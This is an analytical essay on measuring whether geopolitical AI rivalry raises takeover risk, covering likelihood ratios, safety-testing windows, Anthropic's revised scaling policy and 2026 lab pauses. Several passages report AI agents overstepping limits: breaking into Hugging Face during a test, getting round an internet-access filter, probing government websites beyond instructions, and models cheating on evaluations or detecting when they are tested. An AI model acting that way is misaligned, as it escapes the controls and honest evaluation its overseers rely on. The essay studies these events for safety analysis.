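Medical researchers call a related problem the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is something they measure in place of the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives several versions, the first being that a treatment raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that rule this out. For rivalry and testing, the conditions are roughly that shorter tests go with more takeover risk, rivalry shortens tests, and rivalry doesn't lower the risk among cases with equally long tests. The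 last condition may well fail, because rivalry can also delay AI.

A leaked memo might prove that a laboratory cancelled a test because of a Chinese model release, but it wouldn't show whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover overall. Researchers call the reconstruction of such decisions process tracing. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, this method can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect.

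The sum also becomes less accurate when channels interact. In Gan's race between three companies, the 75% risk of catastrophe has two causes, which are the prize for arriving early and the fact that each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. Removing only the first cause lowers the risk to 12%, and removing only the second lowers it to 33%. The prize therefore accounts for 91% of the risk that a common rule would avoid if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes it second, so its share of the sum depends on the order of removal.

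The value of delay also varies in the same model. One more month of delay removes about 33 times as much hazard at the racing pace as at the pace under the common rule, so a figure for $b_i$ is reliable only for small changes from a stated starting point.

Analysts can also count the same effect twice when channels overlap. If a laboratory tests a model for 10 fewer days, it can release the model 10 days sooner. An estimate of the total change in arrival dates already includes those days, so adding them again as lost delay would count them twice.

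### Predictions and comparisons

A prediction should not assume the answer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases catastrophic risk, but it assumes that racing means putting risk reduction behind the goal of being first. That is a reasonable definition, but it can't show that rivalry between states makes laboratories behave that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage care. Researchers therefore have to establish the effect in each setting.

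Some models predict restraint, including Fudenberg and Koh's when the danger is high enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the level of danger at which a state prefers to pause depends partly on the capability gap between it and its rival. Anyone who expects restraint should therefore say in advance what evidence of danger would lead to a pause, and at what capability gap.

Each prediction also has to be precise enough for people to agree on whether it came true. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of forecasting an American recession. Whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" is too vague a question, but whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink within six months is specific and clearly connected to the outcome. Similarly, "laboratories will take safety less seriously" is a poor prediction about rivalry. A better one concerns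 the testing window, the time evaluators have with a model before its developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company.

Comparing testing windows after a release by the rival bloc with those after a release by a domestic competitor can help separate state rivalry from commercial competition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American laboratories normally allow 20 days for testing. They allow 16 after a strong American release and 13 after an equally strong Chinese one. Commercial competition could explain four of the seven days cut after the Chinese release, so only the other three suggest an effect of rivalry between states.

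*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a similar design for share prices, covering the day of each release and the five days after. Shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure by 1.7 percentage points around 29 releases by leading developers, including China's DeepSeek, and by 1.0 point around 36 releases by other developers. A researcher could instead sort releases by bloc and measure testing windows rather than share prices. This would be harder because share prices change every day, but a laboratory finishes testing a major model only a few times a year.

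The extra three days might still have another cause. A Chinese model might be cheaper than its American competitors, or its developer might let anyone download it, and either would increase the commercial pressure. Researchers should therefore compare releases that are similar in price, capability and availability. A new tool that automates tests could also shorten windows without making anyone less careful. If the tool arrived just as relations between the blocs got worse, the shorter windows would look like an effect of rivalry. An election can create the same confusion by bringing in a government that is both hostile to the other bloc and opposed to regulation.

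This comparison can also miss part of the effect. If general hostility shortens every test by five days, whoever made the latest release, the difference in test length after Chinese and American releases will not include those five days. To detect this effect, a researcher would need to compare calmer and tenser periods, or laboratories in countries more and less involved in the rivalry.

### Assigning a likelihood ratio

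Suppose testing windows get shorter, and an analyst thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if rivalry raises takeover risk and 0.6 if rivalry lowers it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, so the shorter windows are weak evidence that rivalry raises the risk. The 0.6 is high because commercial competition can shorten tests in either case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that cut planned evaluations short to respond to a competitor's breakthrough, and public companies under pressure to show investors progress every quarter.

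Now suppose testing windows shrink more after a rival bloc's release than after a domestic one. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.6 if rivalry raises the risk and 0.2 if rivalry lowers it, a ratio of 3. This observation is less likely than shorter tests under either hypothesis, but it distinguishes better between the two.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts, describes his method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how "diagnostic" each item is. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help in choosing between them, however striking it is. People who support one hypothesis easily miss this because they tend to check the evidence only against their own.

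The columns should also contain definite hypotheses. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, imagine a murder scene where police find suspect A's glove. The glove is weak evidence against A if the only other plausible killer is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the alternative is a stranger. "A didn't do it" covers both alternatives, so nobody can say how likely the glove would be if A were innocent without separating them.

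The hypothesis that rivalry lowers the risk also covers several possibilities. Rivalry might make governments inspect laboratories more closely, in which case tests should rarely shrink after a Chinese release. Or it might delay AI, in which case tests could shrink quite often but the delay would outweigh the harm. Suppose the probability that tests shrink after a release is 0.05 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is the 0.2 used in the example. But someone who thinks delay is the only serious possibility should use 0.35, which lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.7. Even convincing evidence that rivalry shortens tests may therefore be fairly weak evidence that it raises takeover risk.

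A large ratio isn't enough to make an indicator worth watching, because the event may be very unlikely to happen. Dai and colleagues measure an indicator by its value of information, the amount by which they expect it to reduce uncertainty:

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - qH(p_1) - (1-q)H(p_0),$$

$$H(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

Here $p$ is the current probability that rivalry raises the risk, and $q$ is the probability of the observation. The probability that rivalry raises the risk becomes $p_1$ if the observation occurs and $p_0$ if it doesn't. At $p = 0.5$, a complete answer would resolve one bit of uncertainty. The table starts from $p = 0.5$ and uses invented probabilities.

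| Observation | Probability if rivalry raises the risk | Probability if rivalry lowers it | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests get shorter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Tests shrink more after a rival bloc's release than after a domestic one | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| A government publicly orders a laboratory to skip its tests | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.008 |

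The public order has by far the highest ratio but is the least useful indicator, because it would almost certainly never happen. The table also gives a ratio for each event's absence. If tests didn't get shorter, the odds that rivalry raises the risk would halve, which is a bigger change than shorter tests would cause in the other direction.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions about possible warning signs and asked eight highly skilled forecasters how each answer would change their minds. The most informative question in their comparison, about an AI disaster that kills many people and meets an ineffectual response, had 6.3% of the maximum possible value. A question about restrictions on computing power had 0.13%. The group of forecasters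 was small and the study was about extinction, not the effect of rivalry, but the results suggest that no single indicator is likely to settle whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of takeover.

The choice of questions made a large difference, however. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. AI systems may eventually make this work cheaper, but when Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose questions, even the best ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates.

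### Combining indicators

Bayes' rule gives the odds after two observations, $E_1$ and $E_2$. With plus for "rivalry raises the risk" and minus for "rivalry lowers it",

$$\frac{P(+\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(-\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid +)}{P(E_1\mid -)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid +,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid -,E_1)}.$$

If the odds start even, a single likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The same ratio would move someone who started at 20% to 43%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report likelihood ratios and let readers apply them to their own starting probabilities. Readers who start with different probabilities may then at least agree on whether the evidence should raise or lower them.

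The last fraction in the formula compares how likely the second observation is under each answer, given the first. In the testing example, if laboratories cut tests most after Chinese releases, shorter tests are almost certain whichever answer is right. The second observation then has a ratio close to 1, so the total stays close to 3. Multiplying the separate ratios of 1.33 and 3 would give 4, which overstates the evidence.

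Suppose we start from even odds and have three indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, the combined odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. If they all repeat the same information, as three newspaper reports about one leaked memo would, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If they partly overlap, the second indicator's ratio might fall to 1.5 and the third's to 1.2, which gives odds of 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

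Overlap between pieces of evidence can be hard to notice. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The informant can't have influenced the article but may have read it, so the two accounts don't count as independent confirmations. Indicators of rivalry can also share causes. Kempkey and colleagues identify five factors that recur across their routes from conflict to catastrophe, including less time for decisions and great powers' perception of threat. They warn that estimating the routes separately may count a shared cause more than once, and may understate the combined effect of routes that reinforce each other.

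Before combining indicators, an analyst should list the likely causes of each one and group the indicators that share a cause. Shorter tests, faster military adoption of AI and fewer joint safety meetings might look like three separate findings, but one change of government could produce them all.

Fairfield and Charman regard evidence as decisive at about 1,000 to 1. Reaching that would take ten fully independent indicators, each with a ratio of 2, far more than anyone is likely to find. They also admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) nevertheless defends the approach against critics who doubt that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Using ranges can limit the arbitrariness. If the 0.6 in the example could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and the 0.2 anything from 0.15 to 0.3, the ratio lies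 between 1.7 and 4.7. Every ratio in that range supports the same answer, but the range is too wide to justify reporting a probability to the nearest percentage point.

### Common mistakes and their remedies

The simplest mistake is to treat the level of an indicator as an effect of rivalry. Tests may be short while rivalry is intense, but they might be just as short without it. Analysts can avoid this mistake by looking for a difference between cases with more and less rivalry, as in the comparison of Chinese and American releases. Likewise, long tests during a tense period don't show that rivalry is harmless, because they might have been even longer in a calm one.

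Changes in rivalry can also be an effect of AI developments rather than a cause, as when alarm over Anthropic's model Mythos led Washington and Beijing to explore an emergency channel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, notes that competitive pressure might worsen geopolitical tension "or vice versa". To address this, analysts can study changes in rivalry caused by events outside AI, such as a collision between warships, and check that any change in testing came afterwards.

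Experiments avoid the problem because researchers set the conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. The results suggest that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early choices all contributed to unsafe development, so a taste for risk alone can't explain it. But the players didn't have chip plants or intelligence agencies, as states do, and falling behind in a game isn't the same as hostility between states. The experiment makes it more plausible that fear of falling behind leads to unsafe development, but it doesn't measure how large that effect is outside the game.

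Secrecy is a more serious problem, because it can hide the worst cases. Suppose ten laboratories publish their testing times. Five test for 20 days and five for 10, so the average is 15. Rivalry then grows, and the five quicker laboratories cut their tests to 5 days and stop publishing. The true average falls to 12.5 days, but the published average rises to 20. Someone who relied on the published figures would conclude that rivalry had made laboratories more careful.

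The remedy is to count the laboratories that don't publish and calculate the average under extreme assumptions. If these five laboratories do no testing, the average is 10 days, and if they test as long as the others, it is 20. The original average of 15 lies between these, so it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether testing became longer or shorter. The growing number of laboratories that don't publish may itself be an indicator, but it needs its own likelihood ratio because laboratories might also stop publishing to protect commercial secrets.

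Delays in disclosure, like the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cause similar problems. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before the public learns of it. An analyst who measures the testing window up to public release could then record a long window for a model that engineers had relied on from the first day. It is better to end the window when wide internal use begins, if that date is available, and to revise old figures if the date becomes available later.

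People may manipulate an indicator once they know others are watching it. A laboratory could give two evaluators early but limited access and report a 30-day testing window. Governments could hold safety meetings at which nobody shares information. One remedy is to measure several things that are difficult to fake together, such as the length of access, the number of evaluators and the share of serious faults that users find only after release. Another is to have outside evaluators keep the records.

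Statements about motives need similar care. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X" and not as X itself. Suppose an executive says that his company shortened its tests because of China. He might well say so if it were true, but rivalry is also a convenient excuse for a commercial decision. If he had a 50% chance of saying it when it was true and a 40% chance when the real reason was commercial, his statement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 for the claim about his motives, and it would be even weaker evidence about takeover risk.

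The last mistake is to pick indicators after seeing the data. Suppose rivalry lowers the risk, but each of 20 independent indicators has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that rivalry raises it. On average, four will be wrong, and anyone who reports only those can make a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

### Registering predictions in advance

Researchers can avoid selective choice by publishing the indicators and their likelihood ratios before anyone knows the results. McCaslin and colleagues recorded how much forecasters expected each answer to change their beliefs. They suggest that later research could check, as answers arrive from 2030, whether the forecasters' beliefs change as expected. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and the chance of extinction given each indicator's outcome.

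People who disagree should ideally choose the indicators together, since each side will object to measures that favour the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such attempt, with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI. A similar group on rivalry could include people who expect the effects of haste to outweigh those of delay and people who expect the opposite. They would have to agree on the measurements, but not on the probabilities.

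If researchers register their predictions publicly in advance, laboratories could see which indicators will be measured and game them. Researchers can avoid this by depositing some predictions with a trusted third party, who records the date and publishes them only after the measurement period. For events that have already happened, researchers can choose indicators from one period and test them on another that they have not yet examined.

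A registered prediction about testing might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Channel | Less testing |
| Measure | Days from evaluators' first access until release or wide internal use, whichever comes first |
| Comparison | The next American model after a leading Chinese release, against the next after an equally strong American release |
| Result to look for | Windows at least two days shorter, on average, after Chinese releases |
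| Probability if rivalry raises the risk | 0.6 |
| Probability if rivalry lowers the risk | 0.2 |
| Missing figures | Calculate once with zero days and once with the longest published window |
| Overlap | No separate ratio for a general shortening of tests |
| End date | A fixed date, whatever the results look like by then |

The entry should also state how much takeover risk its author thinks each lost day of testing adds. Otherwise someone who dislikes the result can accept that tests became shorter, lower the estimate from 0.2 points a day to 0.1, and keep their original conclusion.

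## Safety testing under competitive pressure

Rivalry can raise the risk of AI takeover by pushing laboratories to test a model less so they can release it weeks earlier. Most testing happens inside private companies, so outsiders must rely on several imperfect measures.

### What to measure

| Measure | Sign of pressure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | Evaluators get fewer days | Automated tests can do the same work faster, and a long window can contain little work |
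| Version tested | Evaluators see an early version but not the final one | The last changes may be trivial, or they may add a dangerous ability |
| Evaluators' access | Usage caps, or no view of the model's reasoning | Wide access helps little if the model behaves differently during tests |
| Share of computing power and staff on safety | The share falls | A small share of a large budget can buy more work, and companies can relabel other work as safety |
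| Delays for safety | Fewer or shorter delays | Companies may keep delays quiet, or give safety as the reason for a commercial delay |
| Written safety rules | Rules loosen when a competitor moves | A company can stay careful after dropping a rule, or ignore a rule it keeps |

Automation makes the length of a testing period especially hard to interpret. Suppose people once ran 500 tests on a model in 50 days, and software now runs 5,000 in 5 days. The shorter period is probably better for finding faults that testers already know to look for, but it may be worse for finding surprises. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4 found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months.

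Testers may also learn less from each day of testing than they used to. They often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that this check is becoming less effective, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says that models also cheat more in tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. A laboratory could keep a 20-day testing window and still find fewer faults, whether or not it had a rival.

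The version testers receive also matters. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints (copies of a model saved before development ends) and some versions with fewer safety restrictions. Early access gives testers more time, but the company may change the model afterwards. If testers receive an early version 30 days before release and the final one 3 days before, the company can truthfully report a 30-day window. A useful dataset would record both dates, along with any usage caps.

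Safety budgets are also hard to interpret. If a laboratory's computing power quadruples while the share used for safety falls from 10% to 5%, its safety researchers have twice as much computing power as before. They could still be falling behind, since more capable models may need more than twice as much safety work.

### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI allowed six months for GPT-4 but only days, sometimes less than a week, for later models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reports a cut from months to days. According to JikGuard, the Financial Times spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. These articles all repeat one investigation,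 so they count as one piece of evidence.

The reported fall in testing time, from about 180 days to fewer than 7, is too large to blame on faulty memory, even if some of the eight sources misremembered details or held a grudge. It is harder to know what the shorter tests missed. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models. Some of its researchers disagreed, and said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons. If they were right, automation can't explain the whole reduction, because OpenAI had dropped some of the work instead of doing it faster. However, the comparison with GPT-4 makes the reduction look more worrying than a comparison with a smaller release would. GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, and a modest update to a familiar model may need less time.

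The accounts also differ about which competitors mattered. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, all American. Windows Central adds DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models, it says, beat OpenAI's on many benchmarks at a fraction of the development cost. Because such low costs make DeepSeek a commercial competitor too, its inclusion doesn't clearly show rivalry between states.

Axios reported similar complaints in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model and soon reached its usage cap. The number of days can therefore overstate the amount of testing. If five groups equally share a connection that one group could use fully, each gets the equivalent of two days of testing in a ten-day window.

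The 2025 and 2026 reports do not together establish a trend. If OpenAI's testers already had only days in April 2025, the testers who had lost weeks by July 2026 either worked with other companies or had regained some time in between. Both reports rely on people's memories rather than a list of dates.

Chan's explanation for the short testing windows doesn't depend on rivalry. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test their unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side", and he thinks this leads to short windows and limited access. A law that guaranteed access could help even if relations between the blocs stayed the same.

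Some governments raise the cost of testing in one small way, by bidding for information about software flaws that testers also want. They want the flaws for hacking, and would presumably bid for them without any race to build AI. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test in which models would attack software through serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. A test with ten of them could cost up to a million dollars.

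A testing window that ends at release may also miss the most dangerous period. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a clever misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, supports his argument. This is another reason to end the testing window when wide internal use begins.

In its history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its own rules had ended. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poorer tests. The change allows longer gaps between tests, but it also made each test more thorough if Anthropic used the extra time as intended. An analyst who looked only at the written rules would record only the loosening.

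### A pledge that depends on competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised that, regardless of what anyone else did, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

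On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its binding AI safety pledge. The Edge Singapore reports that the company said it would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it called the change necessary to remain competitive. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, Anthropic would still consider slowing down if it had a significant lead, or if it had strong evidence that every company developing highly capable models was taking robust precautions. If competitors press ahead with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay".

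The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also includes commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Anthropic justifies this structure as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

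This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety rules, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason in writing. The condition about a significant lead resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead. However, Anthropic acted on a prediction, and wrote in the same policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

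The new policy could make a joint slowdown easier. Under the old pledge, competitors could count on Anthropic to pause regardless of what they did, so holding back themselves would not have made Anthropic any more likely to pause. Under the new policy, a competitor that adopts strong protections gives Anthropic a reason to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh describe this kind of mutual restraint, which works only if companies can check on each other. If they can't, the new policy only removes Anthropic's promise to pause.

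The evidence on rivalry between states is much weaker, since a "competitor" could be OpenAI as easily as a Chinese company. Tech Newsday reports that the change coincided with a meeting between US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Hegseth's side reportedly told Anthropic to roll back safeguards for military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. The threat shows that a government can pressure a company to loosen its safeguards, but it concerned how the military could use Anthropic's models, not whether Anthropic would pause development. The timing alone doesn't show that the threat influenced the new policy.

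Hostile states also make part of Anthropic's policy stricter. For AI that could automate large research teams, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop even the best-resourced governments from stealing a model. Developers would need less protection from each other if they all belonged to a credible safety regime. Rivalry could therefore make a company less willing to pause while giving it more reason to protect its models from theft.

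A company that loosens a safety rule doesn't always become less cautious. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and four months later it paused some of its training.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier training environments for several weeks and halted its external cybersecurity evaluations, some of which had become dangerous. Halting the evaluations was probably a sensible precaution,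 but an analyst who counted only tests would record it as less safety work.

A broader halt followed after 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had also gone beyond their instructions, by probing American government websites over the summer.

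OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its leading model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best evidence that tests can still change a decision under heavy competition, because OpenAI held the model back in the same month that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

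These decisions count somewhat against Tan's prediction that "warning shots" will fail to slow a race. They don't refute it, because he writes about states and because OpenAI resumed its largest training run within weeks of the August pause. They fit better with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which even companies that care only about profit slow down when the danger is high enough.

#### Despite rivalry or because of it?

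The companies reportedly paused because their own systems behaved dangerously, which would have been alarming even without rivalry. The companies also had commercial reasons to stop. Customers are unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other organisations may face lawsuits. Evidence that rivalry caused a pause might be a record of officials demanding one because they feared that China would steal the model or mistake an escaped agent for an American attack.

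Without a foreign competitor close behind, OpenAI might also have paused for two months instead of two weeks.

More pauses don't necessarily mean more caution, because haste may cause incidents, which lead to pauses. In a hypothetical example, laboratories under weak rivalry have one serious incident a year and pause after 80% of them, an average of 0.8 pauses a year. Under intense rivalry they test less, have four incidents a year and pause after half of them, an average of two pauses a year. They pause more often despite being less careful. A better indicator is the share of serious incidents that lead to a pause, together with how long the pause lasts and what the laboratory fixes before it resumes.

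#### Promises to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two sets of pauses. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

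Evaluators inside a laboratory could watch models during training, which would partly answer Hobbhahn's objection. The other two proposals need several companies or governments to agree. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, yet Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. A company may accept a delay whose length it controls but refuse one that depends on its competitors.

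On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The same terms apply to every signatory, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that falls behind its rivals could therefore cut its safety tests and risk little more than its reputation.

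The accord could reflect closer state scrutiny, which would lower takeover risk. It could also be a light substitute for stricter rules that the government rejected for fear of losing to China. At least one of the companies had publicly asked for more, since OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, but he might have taken the same position without a foreign rival because he dislikes regulation. The accord is therefore weak evidence about rivalry until it is clear whether auditors delay a release that a company wants to make.

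### Evidence about cause and effect

News reports can't show what a laboratory would have done without a competitor. Researchers have studied that question more directly by having people play a game that simulates a race and by examining a real scientific race.

#### A race between players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired people recruited online as competing companies. In each round, a player could develop a technology safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half steps. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

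The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

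The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and the paper reports its effect inconsistently. One caption describes more unsafe play at the two higher risks, while the main regressions weakly suggest the opposite.

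The findings about competition are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for these patterns. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In the two fullest versions, a player who had just played safely had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just played unsafely. In the type of model the researchers had originally registered, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

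The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had played safely, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe development by about 30%, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 in one, 0.113 in the other). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates imply that players took slightly more risks when they were ahead.

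The experiment can't show how much rivalry matters overall, because it varied only the private risk. Every player had an opponent and competed under the same rules. Unlike a reckless state, a reckless player also couldn't cause a disaster for the opponent. The results do make it plausible that if one bloc cut its precautions, the other would copy it. To study hostility itself, researchers could vary how much a player suffers when the opponent wins.

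#### A race between scientists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 of these structures in a public database. The database scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data, so they could measure quality without asking for anyone's opinion.

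They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts that were available before anyone had solved it. Structures near the top of this ranking were about 60% more likely to attract a race than those near the bottom. University and industry scientists finished the top-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

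Promising proteins might be harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about publishing first, and only 19% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with 83% of other groups' structures. They spent more time on the promising structures, and the quality of their work fell less steeply than other groups' did. After subtracting the pattern in these groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened working time by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

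In a randomised survey, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a competing team almost certainly existed and others that it almost certainly didn't. Those who expected a competitor planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. In a larger survey, with 8,237 responses, competition also shortened projects in fields from ecology to physics.

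Scientists planned only slightly fewer checks with a third less time, so lost days of AI testing may not all be equally harmful, because some of that time may be slack. However, scientists may overstate how careful they would be, and the database shows a clear loss of quality in their actual work.

Later teams repeated many of the rushed experiments and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Nobody could repeat a safety test after an AI takeover, so a similar loss of quality in safety testing could matter far more.

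The protein study offers strong evidence that competition can make experts hurry and do worse work. It is less informative about states, because the scientists wanted credit and didn't fear that a rival laboratory would attack them. The most relevant finding is about the publicly funded groups, whose behaviour suggests that people can avoid rushing even the most coveted projects when their employer doesn't reward them for being first. A national AI project might work that way when international tensions are low, but a government in an intense rivalry would probably reward speed.

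### Separating state rivalry from commercial competition

The evidence that competition puts pressure on testing is fairly good, but almost none of it isolates competition between states. More specific company statements could help. For example, if Anthropic ever continues dangerous development because it lacks a lead, it could name the competitor. Naming an American company would suggest commercial competition, while naming a Chinese one would be more ambiguous.

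Comparing how long laboratories test their models after Chinese releases and after American ones would be better, but it might take a long time. As an invented example, suppose testing windows have a standard deviation of eight days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-day difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 112 models in each group. For a ten-day difference, they would need only about 10. Because each laboratory releases only a few major models a year, researchers could detect only a large effect soon.

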